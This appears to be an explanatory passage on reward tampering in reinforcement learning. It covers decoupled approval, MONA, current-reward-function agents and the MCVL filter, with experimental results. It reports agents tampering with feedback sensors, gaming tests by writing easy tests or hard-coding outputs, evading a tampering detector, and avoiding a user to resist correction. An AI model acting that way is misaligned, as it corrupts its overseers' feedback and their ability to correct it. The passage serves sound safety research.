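If the designers fit a reward predictor to this feedback while the policy stays fixed, its prediction for action k in state s converges to h(s, k) plus the average corruption in that state. The bias now depends only on the state, not on the action, so it no longer changes which action looks best.

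But the policy changes during training, so pooling old and new records can bring the problem back. Suppose the robot presses 10% of the time in one half of the records and 90% in the other.

| Average feedback on | Pressing 10% of the time | Pressing 90% of the time | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| Press | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

Doing the task gets better feedback than pressing the sensor in each half of the records, but pressing looks better when the halves are combined. Most of the questions about pressing come from the half where the robot was usually pressing, so their answers included more of the false reward. A predictor fitted to all the records would lead the robot to press its sensor, even though the robot's choice of questions never affected the corruption.

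Uesato and colleagues found this effect in a version of their method based on Q-learning, whose estimates pool old and new feedback. They correct it by weighting each piece of feedback in inverse proportion to the chance that its question was asked. In the table, this gives the two halves equal weight for both actions, so the averages become 1.1 for the task and 0.5 for pressing, restoring the true gap of 0.6.

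One test used a task with a good action worth 1 and a corrupting action worth 0 that added 10 to the feedback. A run counted as a success if the good action had the higher estimate on more than 80% of steps. Decoupled Q-learning succeeded in 98% of 100 runs with the weights but in only 15% without them, and Q-learning without decoupling never succeeded. The policy-gradient version succeeded in 95% of runs. It needs no weights because it uses each answer once, under the policy that produced the question. On 1,000 randomly generated tasks, it reached at least 80% of the supervisor's return in all of them, while the version without decoupling did so in 35%.

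### The REALab experiment

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues also tested decoupled approval in REALab, the simulated world where a pair of movable blocks, called a register, stores the feedback. The task was to collect apples. Small apples in a large room were worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. An agent could also carry a block somewhere else to raise its feedback by far more than any apple was worth.

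A neural network trained on the true reward acted as the supervisor. It rated actions by how many apples they would lead to, without checking for tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the feedback the supervisor gave.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
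| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate at which an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate.

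Most of the improvement came from approval rather than decoupling. Switching from standard training to approval cut the tampering rate from 78% to 18%, and decoupling cut it by another 12 percentage points. An agent that maximizes only the approval for its current action gains nothing by crossing the room to reach a block. Kumar and colleagues describe such an agent collecting apples normally until its path took it next to a block, which it then picked up and carried. Decoupling also removed the incentive to pick up an adjacent block.

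The results are averages of two training runs with different random seeds. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the standard agent, whose rate varied by 20. The difference between 18% and 6% is therefore probably real. Returns could vary by almost 1 between runs, so 13.4 and 13.7 are effectively the same. Unlike the standard agent, the approval agents also had a supervisor that already knew how to do the task.

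In a second task, where the supervisor had learned to disapprove of tampering, all the approval agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling seems to help most when the supervisor can't recognise tampering. Uesato and colleagues also used a learned tampering detector to penalise a standard agent, but the agent eventually found ways to tamper that the detector missed.

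### Corruption that depends on the question

The proof requires tampering to affect the feedback on every action equally. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the feedback specifically for questions about themselves. Kumar and colleagues imagine an automated assistant that gets its user addicted to games. If the assistant later asks whether it should suggest a game, the user will say yes, even if the assistant is doing something else at the time.

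Suppose pressing the sensor adds 1 only to feedback about pressing. If the robot presses with probability p, the average feedback is p for pressing and 0.6 for the task. Training therefore discourages pressing as long as p is below 0.6, whereas without decoupling it would encourage pressing at any p. So decoupling can still protect an agent that rarely tampers. The blocks in REALab don't satisfy the assumption exactly, and Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method works there for a similar reason.

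The protection weakens if tampering has large or lasting effects. If pressing adds 10 instead of 1, training starts to encourage it once p exceeds 0.06. If each press adds 1 to the feedback about pressing for the next 100 steps, a robot that presses on 1% of steps corrupts about 63% of that feedback, which is enough to make pressing look better than the task.

Some non-additive corruption does less harm. If pressing makes the sensor read 1 for every action, the average feedback is p for pressing and 0.6(1 − p) + p for the task. The task's average is higher by 0.6(1 − p), so training still favours the right action, but learning slows as pressing becomes more common. Once the sensor is permanently stuck at 1, every action gets the same feedback and the agent can learn nothing from it.

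### Observers who make the same mistakes

The majority vote works only if right observers outnumber wrong ones. This condition is plausible when one sensor fails in a few places, because the robot can ask about the shower from many rooms where the sensor works. But if the robot asks the same mistaken person in every room, it gets the same wrong answer each time.

Many developers now use panels of language models as judges, hoping that different models will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and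 about 94% expected if the models' errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced less than one such pair on average.

Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of N judges is worth with the formula

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here ρ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The same effect appears in the variance of the share of judges who are right, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives as

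p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

for judges who are each right with probability p. As N grows, this approaches p(1 − p)ρ instead of zero.

The pattern is similar when models answer questions themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

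The results are evidence against treating several similar judges as independent observers, although none of these models had tampered with anything and they were answering questions rather than observing states. One trusted observer, the other condition in the theorem, may help more than many similar ones.

### Supervisors who can't foresee the consequences

Approval is useful only if the supervisor can tell which actions will turn out well. The REALab supervisor could, because it had learned from the true reward. A person has to guess, and decoupling makes this harder because the agent may never carry out the action the person is rating. If the person wrongly believes that standing in the shower cleans the robot's brushes, decoupled feedback will teach the robot to stand there. In the proof, this error is part of h(s, k) and does not cancel.

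*RLHS* (2025) addresses raters' poor foresight by showing them a simulation of what happens after the interaction. An assistant's answer can distort a rater's prediction of how useful it will be, for example by sounding confident. Raters who see the simulated outcome depend less on that prediction, and the paper proves that hindsight feedback generally reduces misalignment.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* for keeping outcomes out of the feedback. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. It is meant to prevent multi-step cheating, in which an early action sets up a later reward. If an early step looks pointless or suspicious to the overseer, the agent gets no credit for what the step makes possible.

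MONA was tested on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. With MONA, the model earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In another task, an agent in a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that blocked the camera could score twice. In the published neural-network results, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and the MONA agent in none.

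In MONA, the overseer rates the action the agent takes, so the feedback is not decoupled. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about that action. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected test outputs.

The third task shows why foresight matters for decoupling. A language model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, so the model could gain reward by signalling nationality in the rewritten text. Under ordinary training, it learned to do this through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. MONA prevented this when a language model rated the rewritten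 text directly.

Farquhar and colleagues then tried a kind of approval they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. A separate, frozen model made the loan decision from the rewritten text, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The cheating came back because the frozen model also responded to the tone. Decoupling can keep an action from corrupting its own evaluation, but it can't correct an evaluation that was already wrong. Here the reward itself favoured using nationality, so separating the feedback from the agent's own later actions didn't help.

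The more approval depends on real outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. An overseer who approves only of steps in their own plan gives the most protection but limits the agent to strategies the overseer could have thought of. Between these extremes, the overseer can approve plans they recognise as good but didn't devise. Even then, the agent is unlikely to learn a move like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which expert Go players at first took for a mistake. Because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 and see it as preparation for more capable ones.

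Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer in the camera task with a learned one. One classifier predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another whether it belonged to cheating, and the reward was the difference between their outputs. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. That agent trained for 1,536 steps rather than about a million, and most settings had only one run. Heath warns that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, and that longer training might bring back either the intended behaviour or the cheating.

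## Can a predictor trained on clean data reject later corruption?

A predictor trained on clean data can reject later corruption if the data are in fact clean and something keeps later false rewards out of its training. The predictor can then be used to estimate whether learning from a new reward would make the agent's behaviour worse. In seven small tasks, a filter built on this idea stopped agents from learning to exploit false rewards. But the filter can't correct an error already present in the supposedly clean data, and it may reject true rewards that differ from the predictions.

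### Judging the future by the present reward function

Suppose the robot could reprogram its reward function so that every step earns 1. If it maximises the reward it will receive, it reprograms itself, because that returns 10 and cleaning the kitchen returns 8. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the robot scores the states it predicts for each plan with the reward function it has now. A reprogrammed robot would have no reason to clean and might stand in the hallway forever, which scores 0 under the current function. Cleaning the kitchen still scores 8, so the robot leaves its reward function alone.

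Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. Let Θₜ be the reward function in force at time t, and R(Sₜ; Θₜ) the reward it gives to the state Sₜ. At time k, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

and a current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

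In the earlier causal diagram, the new objective removes the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, through which the agent earns reward by changing the reward function. R₂ now depends on Θ₁, which was in place before the agent acted.

The agent also has to foresee how a change would affect its own later behaviour. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its goal to "always 1". If the program scores each future position by the goal it will have then, it exploits the bug. If it uses its present goal but ignores the effect on its later moves, it is indifferent to the change and may make it by accident. If it uses its present goal and foresees the effect, it leaves the goal alone, because with the new goal it would stop trying to win. The paper's proof of this assumes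 that the program knows which actions modify it. Simulations in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) show that even agents built this way don't always keep their reward function.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the principle in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a grid with more rocks than diamonds. The agent is initially rewarded for bringing diamonds to a goal area, but it can push a word that makes rocks count instead. A standard agent soon learned to push the word and collect rocks instead of diamonds, which raised its observed reward. The current-reward-function agent learned one value function for rocks and another for diamonds, and at each step it followed the one that matched the current rule. It collected diamonds and left the word alone. This confirms that the change of objective removes the incentive to tamper, but the designers had given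 the agent a correct reward function, whereas a learned predictor may be wrong.

### When the present reward function is wrong

In another version of the game, Everitt and colleagues start the agent with a reward function that wrongly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between +1 and −1. Everitt and colleagues work out the best policy for three kinds of agent.

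| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the current function and foresees that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Uses the current function and plans as if it would always keep it | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles | Diamonds |

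The second agent avoids the user because its action can still affect its reward through one path, A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. If the user corrects the reward function, the agent's next action will be aimed at diamonds, and the current function gives that future a low score. So the foresight that stopped the chess program from changing its goal also makes an agent resist correction, like the agent that ran away from both the expert and the fool.

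The third agent has no reason to resist correction, because it plans as if no correction would affect its later actions. But it also makes no effort to protect a good reward function from accidents. Its indifference depends on the assumptions that the reward function scores only states of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption fails if other people can read the reward function, and the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

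An agent can also plan for corrections without having an incentive to influence them. It does this by maximising the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent's actions can't change that reward function. But to compute it, the agent needs an accurate model of how the user makes corrections.

### Value reinforcement learning

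Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that has to learn its reward function from rewards it could falsify. The agent holds two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s, whatever produces the reading. C(u) is the probability that a candidate function u is the true reward function, and this implies a probability C(r | s) that r is the true reward in s. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to,

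B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

B predicts with certainty that the reading in the shower will be 1. If C gives only a 10% chance that standing in a shower is worth 1, the two disagree and the robot is not allowed to go there. The designers don't have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor, since the rule depends only on the agent's beliefs.

Without this rule, the agent would behave like an ordinary reinforcement learner. After observing r in state s, it would keep only the candidates that give s a value of r, so it would value the state at r whether or not the reading was true. Suppose a chess program assigns a 2/3 probability to losing being worth −1 and a 1/3 probability to it being worth +1, while a neutral position is worth 0 in both cases. Without the rule, its best plan is to lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1, because it would then value losing at 1. With the rule,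 the expected value of losing is −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the program chooses the neutral position.

Their theorem says that for permitted actions, the expected value of an action a reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

where the sum runs over states and candidate functions. The observed reward has dropped out. The agent can still learn from a reading after it arrives, but it can't choose an action in order to push its beliefs towards an easier goal.

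The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires at least one permitted action. B and C must also agree wherever the sensor is sound. Designers can arrange this by taking a few states they know to be sound and working out C from the agent's predictions there. These states supply the clean data. In a toy experiment with 10 candidate functions and 7 possible rewards, two well-chosen clean states were enough. The ordinary agent always chose a state where its sensor was stuck at the maximum, while the constrained agent could usually choose only among states with a sound sensor.

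The designers must also choose the candidates carefully. If one candidate defines the true reward as whatever the sensor reports, an agent that gave that candidate enough weight would still have an incentive to tamper.

### A filter for new experience

Opryshko and colleagues turned current-reward-function optimisation into a practical filter called Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL). It checks whether learning from a new record would make the agent behave worse, judged by what the agent has learned so far. The procedure has six steps.

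1. The designers collect seed data that contain no false rewards. The algorithm fits a reward predictor to the data by ordinary regression and also trains a value function.
2. The agent acts in the full environment and obtains a new record, consisting of a state, an action, an observed reward and the next state.
3. If the observed reward is close to the predicted one, the algorithm adds the record to its training data. In the grid tasks, close meant within 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1.
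4. Otherwise, the algorithm makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates (5,000 in a typical grid task). One copy learns from the old data plus the new record, the other from the old data alone.
5. It simulates both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores each by its predicted rewards plus the value function's estimate of the rest. Neither the predictor nor the value function changes during this comparison.
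6. If the policy trained with the new record scores at least as well, the algorithm keeps the record. If it scores worse, the algorithm discards the record and restarts the episode.

Suppose the designers collect seed data in the flat after the shower's short circuit is repaired, so the predictor learns 0.8 for the kitchen and 0 for the shower. Later the fault returns and the sensor reads 1 in the shower. The copy that learns from this reading moves to the shower, where its predicted return is 0. The other copy stays in the kitchen, where its predicted return is 8, so the algorithm discards the reading.

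Opryshko and colleagues illustrate the filter with Box Moving, a task in which an agent walks up and down a corridor and has to move a box upwards. Stepping on an arrow moves the box in the arrow's direction. A cell at the bottom gives a false reward of 5, and an agent that keeps returning to it steps on down-arrows and moves the box down. MCVL rejected these rewards. In a second version, the extra 5 comes from a cell at the top and doesn't interfere with moving the box up. The filter accepted every record in this version, and the agent learned the best policy.

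A simpler rule would discard every reward that differs much from the prediction. When Opryshko and colleagues tried this in Box Moving, the agent lost useful information and never reached the best performance. A surprising reward is often one the predictor hasn't yet learned to predict, so MCVL evaluates the behaviour the reward would produce.

### The guarantee

Let J(π) be a policy's true expected return and Ĵ(π) its score in the simulation. Call the policy trained with the new record π₊ and the one trained without it π₀. If neither score is off by more than ε, then

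- MCVL rejects the record whenever J(π₊) < J(π₀) − 2ε
- MCVL never rejects a record that would raise the true return by more than 2ε.

The factor of 2 covers the case where one score is too high by ε and the other is too low by ε. In practice the two errors should partly cancel, because the same predictor scores both policies from the same starting states.

If the simulation is accurate and lasts n steps, the error is at most

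ε ≤ ε_R (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) + γⁿ ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the predictor and the value function for any state-action pair. The grid tasks used γ = 0.95 and typically n = 30, which gives about 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. A predictor error of 0.01 and a value error of 0.2 would therefore make ε about 0.2, and MCVL would catch any record that lowers the true return by more than 0.4.

These errors are measured against the true reward. If the predictor has learned a reward of 1 for the shower, ε_R is 1 and 2ε is more than 31, but returns cannot exceed 20 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee therefore assumes that the predictor is already right about the places where false rewards occur. It also applies to one record at a time, so small losses could add up over many accepted records.

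### Results on seven tasks

Four of the test tasks were small grids and three were simulated robots in MuJoCo.

| Task | Source of false reward | Seed data |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell that pays 5 | Version without the cell |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut with no penalty when the supervisor is away | Supervisor always present |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket that makes every tomato look watered | Version without the bucket |
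| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch that makes rocks pay 10 | Version without the switch |
| Reacher | 50 for holding a robot arm in a small region for 15 steps | Random actions |
| Ant | A bonus for hard impacts at speed | Random actions |
| HalfCheetah | A bonus for running with the front tip close to the ground | Random actions |

The ordinary algorithms learned to exploit the false rewards. In all seven tasks, with ten runs per task, MCVL ended up performing comparably to an agent trained on the true reward. On the three robots, it also did much better than a policy that stopped learning after the seed data, so the filter still allowed the policy to improve. Training with the filter took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as training without it.

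A more familiar defence is to penalise an agent for departing from a safe policy. Opryshko and colleagues checked whether any size of penalty would make the best honest policy score higher than both the safe policy and the one that exploits the false reward. In Rocks and Diamonds, no size worked in any run. In Box Moving, some size worked in at most six of ten runs, depending on how they measured departure. The penalty also lowers the score of a much better honest policy, because that policy departs from the safe one too.

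### Which part does the work?

The regression is the same kind that reproduced corrupted rewards earlier, so it can't be what provides the protection. Without seed data, MCVL did no better in Box Moving than the ordinary algorithm. After 100 training steps in the safe version, some runs avoided the false reward. After 300 steps all of them did, though most hadn't yet learned the best policy for the safe version.

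Even after training on clean seed data, the predictor would soon fit false rewards if it kept learning from every new reward. The filter prevents this, but so does freezing the predictor after the seed data. Opryshko and colleagues also removed the filter and trained an agent on the frozen predictor's output. That agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. This suggests that clean data provide most of the protection, at least in tasks where the predictor can learn the true reward from a small sample.

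The frozen predictor failed where it was inaccurate. In Absent Supervisor, nine of its ten runs ended below the worst run of the agent trained on the true reward, while MCVL performed about as well as that agent. In one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen predictor, and the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. The frozen predictor also failed in Tomato Watering, but MCVL had extra information in that task, so the comparison isn't fair.

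Comparing two fully trained copies also mattered. A version that used less compute compared the policy before and after a single update, and it didn't reliably prevent exploitation. One update rarely changes the policy until the value function already scores the new behaviour highly, so checking the change with the same value function doesn't flag it. Replacing suspicious rewards with large penalties also worked less well than discarding the records, because the penalties discouraged the trained copies from showing the bad behaviour that the filter was supposed to detect.

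### Where do clean data come from?

The designers made a safe version of the grid tasks by removing the source of false reward. They could do this because they had put it there. Designers who know about a real fault can often repair it, so a filter is most useful against faults they don't know about.

Random actions don't require this knowledge, but they produce clean data only if the agent is unlikely to trigger the fault by chance. A randomly moving arm will hardly ever stay in one small region for 15 steps, but a robot wandering around the flat will soon walk into the shower, and the predictor will learn a reward of 1 there. Later readings of 1 will then match the prediction, so the filter won't check them. Opryshko and colleagues expect the same failure in the CoastRunners boat race, where any ordinary play trains the predictor to predict high reward for the targets in the lagoon.

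Other methods could supply some of the clean data. CleanRM worked with 5% clean labels. Decoupled feedback could let the robot learn about the shower while it is still in the hallway. Both methods require someone to know which labels or observers to trust.

Clean data can also be too narrow. When the Absent Supervisor environment showed ten supervisors instead of one, a purely visual change, the predictor's outputs became unreliable, so the filter detected harmful records less consistently. Removing two walls after the seed phase had a similar effect.

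### Rejecting true rewards

Suppose the designers collect seed data just after someone has mopped the kitchen. The predictor learns to predict a reward of 0 for the kitchen and 0.4 for the living room. A week later the kitchen is dirty and the sensor correctly reads 0.8. The copy of the agent that learns from this reading moves to the kitchen, for a predicted return of 0, while the other copy stays in the living room, for a predicted return of 4. MCVL therefore discards the correct reading. It does the same each time this happens, so the predictor never receives the data that would correct it.

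Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial predictor can entrench bad preferences in this way. The filter resembles the agent that avoided the user in the rocks-and-diamonds game, since both use their current reward functions to evaluate how learning would change their later behaviour. A wrong predictor can still improve through rewards that don't conflict with what it rates highly, like the extra 5 at the top of the corridor, but it can't easily learn that something it rates highly is worth less than something new.

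The main Box Moving test has the same ambiguity. If the designers had wanted the agent to press the bottom cell, the seed data and the new rewards could have been the same, and MCVL would still have rejected the rewards. The rejection was correct because the designers did not want the cell pressed and had left it out of the seed data for that reason. Having people review the rejected records would help only if they could tell a faulty reward from a correct one for behavior missing from the seed data.

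### Input tampering

Everything so far assumes that the predictor receives a correct description of the state. An agent that falsifies the description can get a high score even from a correct reward function. In Tomato Watering, the agent can do this with the bucket. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced the task, tested two standard algorithms, and both learned to use the bucket instead of watering.

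MCVL avoided the bucket only because Opryshko and colleagues gave it a simulation that tracked the true state of the garden, which the agent's own observations from the bucket didn't show. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they are standing. If the simulation had shown what the agent would see from the bucket, all the tomatoes would have looked watered and the predictor would have given a high score. A simulation learned from 50 episodes of random actions worked well in Box Moving, but they didn't test a learned simulation in the garden.

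Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proposed a theoretical version of the bucket, the delusion box, which lets an agent replace its observations with any others. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) restates their argument that a reward-maximising agent will use the box. Suppose that, if the box exists, the agent can earn at most 0.8 per step without using it, and that the agent assigns probability p to its existence. Trying to use the box is worth at least p per step, and ignoring it is worth at most 0.8p + (1 − p). Using the box is therefore better once p exceeds about 0.83, and exploration can bring p arbitrarily close to 1.

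Hibbard proposes computing the reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its latest observation. For example, he can't see his dogs, but his satisfaction depends on his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. Such an agent gains nothing from false observations if its model represents them as false. But Hibbard shows this only for two simple examples, and the designers must describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, so their description might match nothing in it. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he adds that the model must be accurate, although an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

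Everitt and colleagues work out when this remedy is possible. In their example, the agent can cover parts of its camera lens with pictures of diamonds, but it sees the real diamonds first and can clear the lens later. A model trained to predict future observations therefore predicts better if it tracks where the real diamonds are, and a reward function that can interpret the model can reward moving them. The same should be possible in the garden, because the agent can step off the bucket and see which tomatoes are dry. If it could never step off, dry and watered tomatoes would look the same from then on, so its model could not learn the difference from later observations.
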